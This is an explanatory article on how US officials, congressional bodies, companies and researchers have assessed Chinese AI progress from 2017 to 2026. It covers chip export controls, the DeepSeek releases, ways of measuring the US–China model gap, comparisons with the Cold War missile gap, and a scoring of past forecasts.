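# US assessments of Chinese AI capabilities and intentions, and the DeepSeek shock of January 2025

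## What is being assessed, who assesses it, and how a gap is measured

US assessments of Chinese artificial intelligence are the judgements that American officials, congressional bodies, companies and researchers publish about how far China has come in AI, what computing power it can draw on and how it intends to use the technology. They go back at least to 2017, when China issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The US government has used them to justify limits on chip sales, and they encourage the idea of an "AI race" that one of the two countries will win. Their best-known test came in December 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that appeared to rival American ones at a fraction of the cost. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025. By the end of that week, many people were calling the episode a "Sputnik moment", after the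 Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in 1957 (Froman, *DeepSeek*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

### Four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: how good Chinese models are, how much computing power China has, how widely it uses AI, and what its leaders and companies want. Chan (2026) addressed them separately in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee in April 2026. The best Chinese models trailed American frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) by "several months or more". The gap in spending on computing power was far larger: Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. China was ahead on at least one measure of adoption, since downloads of Chinese models had passed those of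 American ones on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Chan argued that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise output across industry and public services, and that they are not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as humans at all cognitive tasks. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, do talk about AGI.

Adoption covers both the use of AI inside China and the use of Chinese models anywhere. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 models that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. This count is good evidence of developers' interest, but it shows almost nothing about how many Chinese factories use AI.

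Aims are the hardest to assess, because the evidence consists mostly of plans and speeches. Xi Jinping urged "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI at a Politburo session in April 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says US intelligence agencies wrote in 2025 that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030". Becoming independent of American suppliers and displacing the United States are different goals, but building chip factories would serve both, so an analyst cannot tell from the factories alone which goal Beijing has.

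The four questions are easy to confuse. When Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 that China is "the most capable competitor" in AI, listeners could have taken her to mean models, chips or adoption. After the DeepSeek releases, people also drew conclusions about China's computing power from the quality of a model. Rush Doshi, one of the experts Froman consulted, described two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek must have a hidden supply of advanced chips, while the "hypers" thought it had shown how to cope without them, or had obtained them despite the rules.

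### Training, chips and open weights

The models being assessed are mostly large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. A developer first trains a model by exposing it to enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Inference comes later, when the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Both stages need compute, which Data & Society's *Understanding AI* (2025) defines as the hardware and software resources that process data. Analysts count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A country might have enough compute to train one excellent model but too few chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of users.

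More training compute generally makes a better model, but compute alone doesn't determine how capable a model is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as many. R1 nonetheless scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, because methods improved in the two years between them.

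US chip export controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the wider effort on semiconductors to 2018. A seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which for years presumed it would refuse. The law firm Pillsbury explains that in January 2026 the department moved certain chips to case-by-case review, including Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had cut down for the Chinese market. The controls on machines work more slowly. Without the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits on silicon, Chinese factories must make repeated passes with older machines. Chan notes that this spoils more chips and raises the cost of each good one. A company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing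 any, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing interest in Congress in restricting such remote access.

Training a model produces numbers called parameters, or weights. When a developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's site or an approved connection. "Open source" is a stricter term. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines it as requiring the code and training data as well, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, while most leading American ones do not. This affects assessment because outside testers can run open-weight models on their own machines.

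Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities without the full cost of developing them. Companies routinely distill their own models, and USCC traces the idea to a 2006 paper. They object when a competitor distills their models without permission. American laboratories coined the term "adversarial distillation attack" for this practice, and the term reflects their side of the dispute.

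### The assessors and their interests

The US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, stressed that she was conveying the agencies' judgement and not her own, but said the assessment followed the order of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. The agencies use secret sources that the public cannot check, and their job is to warn. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, points out that officials can face much worse consequences for doing too little about a threat than for doing too much, and that an office set up to counter a danger depends on that danger remaining serious.

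Congress has two bodies of its own. It created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security and to recommend laws, so the commission looks mainly for risks. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, is titled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack". The other body is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose members are politicians seeking legislation and votes. The hearing at which Chan testified was titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so the committee had stated its conclusion before any witness spoke. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by charging that Chinese companies buy what the export controls allow and steal the rest. The advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America reproduces the passage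 in *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

The Commerce Department is in a more awkward position because it both runs the policy meant to hold China back and measures how far behind China is. It licenses chip exports and polices smuggling, and it also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The test scores should be judged separately from his statement, since CAISI's staff describe how they obtained them and others can dispute the method.

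CAISI evaluated Chinese models because the White House directed it to in the AI Action Plan. The White House also acquired a financial interest in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received a 25% fee. A president who permits such sales has reason to present the American lead as safe. Revenue from the fee was slow to arrive. In late February 2026, a Commerce official said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

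The companies' interests are plainer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models, while Chinese competitors give strong ones away. Restrictions on those competitors would protect American sales, and fear of falling behind strengthens any request for public help with electricity or data centres. The laboratories also hold evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, such as the account records behind their distillation accusations. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses customers whenever export controls tighten. It designed the H20 to fall just inside the rules, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, but the Trump administration banned the chip in April 2025 and relented three months later.

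Research institutes have less money at stake, though many take policy positions. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* calls for a complete ban on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that Washington fixates on chips and models while China competes in deployment. An interest in the outcome is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false, and some of the parties with the most at stake also know the most.

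### Points and months

In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University had found the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed. Two and a half weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested about eight months behind. Both statements can be true, because a gap can be stated as a difference in performance or as a lag in time.

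The first uses points. A tester gives two models the same benchmark, a standardised set of tasks, and subtracts one score from the other. The second uses time. The analyst takes the Chinese model's score, looks up when an American model first reached it, and counts the months from that date to the Chinese model's release. Invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a new Chinese model appears in December of each of two years:

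| | Best US score in December | Chinese score in December | US model first reached the Chinese score | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow year | 82 | 80 | December of the year before | 2 | 12 |
| Fast year | 70 | 40 | September of the same year | 30 | 3 |

Suppose American scores rise only from 80 to 82 in a year, perhaps because only the hardest questions are left. A Chinese model two points behind is then a full year behind. If a new method instead raises American scores from 40 to 70 within three months, a Chinese model 30 points behind looks far behind, but it matches the best model in the world from three months earlier.

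Dividing the gap in points by the speed of American progress gives a rough estimate of the gap in months. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI finds that its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. The estimate is rough because progress comes in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months since January 2026, while the rule would predict nearly seven months. It also finds that China has lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14.

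Points on a combined scale need some interpretation. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ, each task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability overtakes difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then stretches the scale so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points stronger solves it three times in four. On this scale DeepSeek's V4 Pro stood at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260.

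The measured lag depends on whether a model is dated by its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be four months further behind if the lag were counted from the announcement, a difference as large as the smallest lag Epoch AI has recorded. Timing also affects a gap measured in points, which widens on the day of a big American release even though nothing has changed in China.

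CAISI's trend compares only models that the public can use. American laboratories work with stronger models before releasing them. If they hold models back longer than Chinese laboratories do, both measures understate the American lead. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the delays differ.

Public test questions can make the gap look smaller than it is. Once questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in training data, and a developer can also tune a model to a famous test. Either raises a model's score more than its ability. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests. The use of non-public tests probably explains only part of the difference, since the two suites also tested different skills.

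Even a clean test has a margin of error. Epoch AI's range for R1 runs from 136.9 to 141.2, which is almost four months of progress at 14 points a year. Analysts therefore can't reliably measure a lag to the month.

### Inaccurate and inflated

Political scientists' standard definition of threat inflation comes from Thrall and Cramer, who describe it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify". Rosenberg distinguishes between people who misjudge a threat, people who knowingly exaggerate it, and people who sincerely believe it is huge and say so loudly to get action. These categories are hard to apply because, as Rosenberg concedes, motives are usually invisible. A Cato Institute chapter that argues against an interventionist foreign policy adds that inflation "need not involve lying". A speaker can describe the worst case accurately but leave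 out how unlikely it is. Someone who quotes the gap in points when that makes it look small, and in months when that makes it look long, is doing something similar.

Under a more usable test, an assessment is inaccurate if later evidence contradicts it, and inflated if the error also supports what the speaker was arguing for. For example, an official might say that China is three months behind when the true gap turns out to be nine months. If the official was asking for subsidies to stay ahead, the claim was inflated. If the official was arguing that export controls had worked, the claim was only inaccurate, because the error weakened that argument.

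The test requires knowing what the speaker is arguing for, because the same overstatement can serve opposite ends. A laboratory can claim that China has nearly caught up to argue for tighter controls, while a chip seller can make the same claim to argue that controls are futile. Understatement can also be self-serving, as when a department responsible for the controls exaggerates how far China trails. A single error proves little, because a forecaster with no motive would still err in the convenient direction about half the time. Suspicion is reasonable when a speaker repeatedly errs in the same direction, or already had evidence that contradicted the claim.

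## 2017 to 2024: from fears that China would overtake to belief in a lead of years

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Chinese AI was to match the most advanced levels abroad by 2020. By 2025 China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 it was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", as translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues in *Full Translation* (2017). The council also wanted the core AI industry to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030.

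The council was franker about China's weaknesses than the plan's reputation suggests. It admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It was also following the lead of Chinese technology giants, which had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*).

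In 2025, US intelligence agencies were still describing a Chinese strategy to displace the United States by 2030, although the plan's three goals don't mention the United States. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was chairman of its parent company at the time, was one of the first prominent Americans to turn the plan into a forecast. In November 2017 he told a Washington security conference that America's lead would continue "over the next five years", after which China would catch up "extremely quickly", according to TechYes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to 'get its act together'* (2017). The World Economic Forum covered the same speech under the headline *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017), although Schmidt had said the United States was still ahead.

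### "Already a done deal"

Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in a 2018 defence bill. Its 15 members approved a 750-page final report in March 2021. They wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to replace America as the leading AI power within a decade "if current trends do not change", according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commissioners also called China an "AI peer" and wrote that "we must win the AI competition", as The Washington Times (2021) reported. They asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and called it a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat.

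The best evidence for a Chinese lead came from particular applications. A week before the commission reported, Schmidt told a Senate committee that the Chinese were "well ahead in areas like face recognition". Overall, however, he put the United States "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, was less alarmed. In January 2021 it had found that the United States still held a substantial lead, though China was closing in fast. Tech Wire Asia's *China is way ahead in the AI game, leaving the US behind* (2021) mentions that finding but goes on to claim that China is ahead.

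The commission's central claim is almost impossible to refute. If China doesn't overtake the United States by 2031, the commissioners can reply that the trends changed, perhaps because Washington took their advice. Several of them had a stake in that advice, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sell computing services to the government.

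Nicolas Chaillan, formerly the US Air Force's first chief software officer, went much further. He resigned in 2021, partly in protest at how slowly the military was modernising. That October he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". Insurance Journal (2021) reported the interview and added that, according to Western intelligence assessments, China would dominate AI and other emerging technologies within about a decade.

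Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software at first hand. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) quotes him as saying that cyber defences in some government departments were at "kindergarten level". His complaints in The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* also concern how the American military modernises. His testimony deserves weight on that subject, but it is poor evidence about Chinese AI. He also had a commercial interest, as Verdict found him listed as founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity start-up with federal agencies among its intended customers.

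### The sceptics count

Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already tried to measure the gap in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018). He chose four inputs to AI: hardware, data, research and commercial companies. For each, he found measures of a country's share of the world total, and he combined them into a score out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other inputs for the two countries to tie.

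China was weakest in hardware. It had 4% of the world semiconductor market in 2015, against 50% for the United States. None of its ten leading chip companies specialised in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips best suited to training AI. Ding thought catching up there might take a long time, "if it happens at all". He offered the index as a first attempt. It measures a country's inputs to AI but not how well the country uses them, a limit he could do little about in 2018.

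OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Chinese search company Baidu answered with Ernie Bot, so there were now products to compare. American executives were citing China in debates over regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that rules might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, replied that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models. Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years at least.

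The three authors had examined individual Chinese models. WuDao 2.0, released in Beijing in 2021, had impressed *Forbes* because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters don't make a better model without more data and compute. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic arithmetic. Of the Chinese models whose chips the authors could identify, 17 ran on Nvidia chips and three on Chinese chips.

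They argued that censorship and regulation would hold China back further. Draft rules from April 2023 would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is very hard to do when much of it is text scraped from the web. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

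Toner, Xiao and Ding advised Americans not to fear an imminent surge in Chinese AI, though they allowed that it might "turn a corner". They compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would fall back if the leaders eased off. That comparison now looks like the article's weak point, because riding in a slipstream also saves energy, so the cyclist can stay close for as long as the leaders keep riding.

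Ding made a different argument against the pessimists in testimony to the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy, and judged that China was far from being a scientific superpower by the second measure. An article in the China Leadership Monitor similarly criticised Schmidt and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison for dwelling on Chinese research and development. This argument would hold even if Chinese laboratories caught up, because it concerns adoption rather than the quality of the best model.

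### The missile gap

Toner, Xiao and Ding warned their readers against repeating the "missile gap", the standard American example of an overestimated rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. US intelligence then had to say how many such missiles it would deploy. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reconstructed the answers in a secret paper that the CIA (1970) placed in its historical archive:

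| Date of estimate | What US intelligence expected or found |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | The Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers now operational |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. A later estimate in the files of the State Department's Office of the Historian lists only four launchers for the first-generation missile, all at one complex. The United States had never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

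The analysts could monitor Soviet test flights and knew a good deal about the missile, but they had almost no evidence about production or deployment. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent of the CIA said he would have preferred to give no numbers. The threat was too serious to leave them out, so analysts assumed the Soviet Union would build what it seemed able to build. They also refused to treat a lack of evidence for missile bases as evidence that the bases didn't exist. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

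The armed services' estimates of Soviet missile strength reflected their institutional interests. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, compares their predictions for mid-1961. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. John F. Kennedy used the Air Force numbers in his presidential campaign.

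Photographs from the Corona satellites settled the matter. The programme's first fully successful flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. One photograph of a missile base could have proved that the missiles existed, but ruling them out meant photographing every place they might be, which took another year. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, called the missile gap a "myth" in a conversation that the president secretly recorded, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

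The precedent fits some AI claims much better than others. Estimates of how many advanced chips China has resemble the missile estimates, since they concern objects that someone may be hiding. Satellites can't photograph a model's ability, but outsiders can test an open-weight model directly, which Americans in 1960 could not do with a Soviet missile.

By mid-1964 American analysts were counting 205 to 235 Soviet launchers, so the forecast of 140 to 200 came true about three years late. A three-year delay matters even more in AI than in a missile race, because published research and downloadable models let a follower move quickly. The comparison with the missile gap also teaches people to distrust high estimates, but in 2023 and 2024 the larger error was to underestimate China.

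### Two or three years behind

By then even Schmidt believed the United States had a comfortable lead. He told a Harvard audience in October 2023 that the country was ahead. After his first trip to China in three years, he said in an interview on his website that the Chinese were "two to three years behind". He gave the same figure at a conference in Washington in 2024, and Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* gives his reasons as China's chip shortage and the effect of sanctions.

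Chinese executives said much the same. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, estimated in an April 2024 podcast that China was about two years behind, and he too blamed the chip restrictions. A company that wants to buy American chips has a reason to stress how much their absence hurts, so his admission may be weaker evidence than it sounds. In a Chinese interview that July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation.

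These estimates were less independent than they looked. Toner, Xiao and Ding had examined actual models, but Schmidt and Tsai both relied on arguments about chips. Their figure of two or three years would hold only if the export controls were limiting compute as intended and Chinese engineers couldn't compensate for the shortfall.

### How the H800 stayed legal

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how US policymakers chose to slow China by restricting its access to chips. The Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on chips to China on 7 October 2022.

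The department judged each chip by its processing power and its transfer speed. Processing power was the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Transfer speed was the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on processing power *and* at least 600 on transfer speed.

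Training a large model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle. The Commerce Department therefore restricted only chips that were both powerful and well connected, which allowed Nvidia to design the H800 for the Chinese market. Nvidia cut the transfer speed of its best chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and kept its main processing power the same. It announced the H800 in March 2023.

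| Nvidia chip | Processing power | Transfer speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Free to sell |

The loophole lasted a year, and the H800 was on sale for a little over half of that time. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped transfer speed from the test, so processing power alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also added a limit based on processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from getting round the rules with clusters of small chips. To make smuggling through third parties harder, it extended the rules to many more countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just below a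 new threshold of 2,400.

Officials could not recall the H800s that Chinese companies had bought legally before the rule changed, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on those chips. Whether the original rule failed therefore depends on how well engineers could work around the slow connections between chips. Officials seem to have underestimated their ability to do so.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. It also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. About 18 close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained shut out. The system also covered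 the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply.

### What was visible in 2024

In May 2024, eight months before the shock, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V2 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and 2 yuan per million of output. The output price was about 28 cents, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their own prices, Alibaba by as much as 97% on one model.

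A low price can mean an efficient model or a company willing to lose money. Liang said DeepSeek was making a small profit. Outsiders couldn't audit that, but they had enough public information to take DeepSeek seriously. The company had published a free technical paper in English describing how V2 did less calculation and used less memory for each answer, and other engineers could check the design.

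Alibaba's open models were also improving. Qwen2 went to the top of Hugging Face's main ranking of open models in June 2024, and Alibaba released the stronger Qwen2.5 family in September. These models made it hard to argue that Chinese laboratories were still producing nothing better than Ernie Bot, although the ranking compared only open models and so didn't show that Alibaba had matched OpenAI.

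In a Bloomberg interview in November 2024, Eric Schmidt said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind and that "I'm now wrong". He said Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models in recent weeks, "which I never thought would be possible". In CEOInterviews' transcript, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he names Qwen and a model spelled "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. At Harvard on 18 November he went further and said the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. He said restricting hardware had "worked for a while", but Chinese firms had found enough chips. He also complained that China subsidised its AI companies and the United States didn't.

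The next day the USCC recommended a vast American programme to build AGI first. The day after that, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online. It was a reasoning model, a type OpenAI had introduced only ten weeks earlier with o1-preview. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on two sets of competition mathematics problems but did clearly worse on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek hadn't yet released the weights or a paper, so caution was reasonable. Still, anyone could try the model in a browser, and its performance was hard to reconcile with a lag of two or three years.

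### Scoring the predictions

The yardstick here is the lag that Epoch AI measured, which has averaged seven months since 2023 and never exceeded 14.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction or estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, July 2017 | In step with the most advanced countries by 2020 | Plausible for face recognition, missed for language models |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | US lead for five years, then rapid catch-up | Close |
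| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | China could surpass the US within a decade | Open until 2031 |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | The US has already lost | Wrong |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China at least two or three years behind | Lag too long |
| Schmidt and Tsai, 2024 | China two or three years behind | Lag much too long |
| Schmidt, November 2024 | The US is falling behind | Wrong in the other direction |

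Schmidt's earliest forecast, made in November 2017, was his most accurate. Five years later, in the month ChatGPT was released, the American lead was plain, and China closed much of the distance over the next two years. In November 2024 he overcorrected. He had learned that the gap was much smaller than he had thought, and he wrongly concluded that it had reversed. He was also asking for more American investment at the time, which makes the claim inflated as well as inaccurate.

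The deadlines for the commission's forecast and the State Council's 2030 goal have not yet passed. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind American ones, a smaller gap than Epoch AI's average. They thought China was unlikely to gain a lasting lead over the United States on its government's timetable. Chaillan could say that his 15 to 20 years aren't up, but that is a weak defence of his claim that the outcome was "already a done deal".

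Toner, Xiao and Ding's criticisms of WuDao and Ernie Bot remain sound, and they erred mostly in expecting slow progress from there. If China had been two or three years behind in 2023 and stayed there, it would have matched GPT-4, released that March, between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. DeepSeek's R1 was well past GPT-4 by January 2025. Their understatement also helped their argument that Washington could regulate AI without losing to China, so it was self-serving by the same test that counts against Schmidt, whether or not they were aware of it.

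Yet their policy conclusion has held up better than the estimate it was based on. They expected heavy regulation to hold Chinese developers back, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up during that time. Although China might have moved faster without those rules, its progress under them weakens the claim that regulating AI means losing to China.

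## November 2024 onward: the claim that China is racing to AGI

On 19 November 2024 the USCC sent Congress its annual report, with 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, according to the opening letter of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, explained the recommendation to Reuters by saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously". The recommendation itself describes only what the United States should do. If Helberg was wrong about China, the commissioners were proposing to start a race rather than join one.

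They wanted Congress to let the government sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the Defense Department to give AI a "DX rating". Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, explained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this would give the government priority for every chip, data centre, model and electrical transformer it thought the project needed, though it couldn't seize private property. He thought the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

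The idea came from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken. He told Axios (2025) the following February that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He left the details to the executive branch. Helberg's evidence deserves close scrutiny partly because he was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts, and a programme built on such contracts might have brought Palantir more of them.

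### The commission's evidence

That evidence would most naturally appear in the report's chapter on new technologies, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which discusses AI at length. Its account of AI begins in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat the best Chinese player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council published its AI plan two months later. In late 2022 ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry again. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to "transform traditional industries with digital technologies".

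These actions show that Beijing takes AI seriously, but none of them concerns AGI, and Li's initiative was about modernising ordinary industries. The commissioners wrote that Beijing wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems and faster battlefield decisions. They wrote that it also wanted to stop depending on technologies that foreigners could cut off.

The commissioners judged that China was having "mixed success". It trailed in advanced chips, and they cited an estimate that its factories were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world cloud market, while the three biggest Chinese providers held about 8%. Two China specialists they quoted thought that buying advanced chips on the scale of OpenAI, Google or Meta was "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies. The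 United States also led in models. Data was the only area in which the commissioners gave each country some advantages.

These findings don't support Helberg's claim, but they don't refute it either, since China could be racing to AGI while behind. The nearest thing in the chapter to a Chinese Manhattan Project is the state's investment in semiconductors, which one estimate put at more than $150 billion since 2014, before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. Chips are needed for AGI, but also for phones, cars and missiles, so this investment alone doesn't show that China is racing to AGI.

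The commissioners could have argued from history, since they mentioned Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and two large state research programmes that began in 1986 and 1997. This record makes a Chinese crash programme for AGI believable. Yet the same chapter cited research on the state's investment funds for strategic industries, most of which fell short of their goals. Even if China could run a crash programme, that wouldn't show that it had started one.

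### Three critics

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, went through the report on the day it came out. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, says that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked Helberg for comment but had not heard back when he published.

Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence required it to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds are very different, so it would be unclear when a project to build AGI had succeeded. The mistakes are embarrassing in a document meant to guide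 national AI policy, but the commissioners could still have been right about what China was doing.

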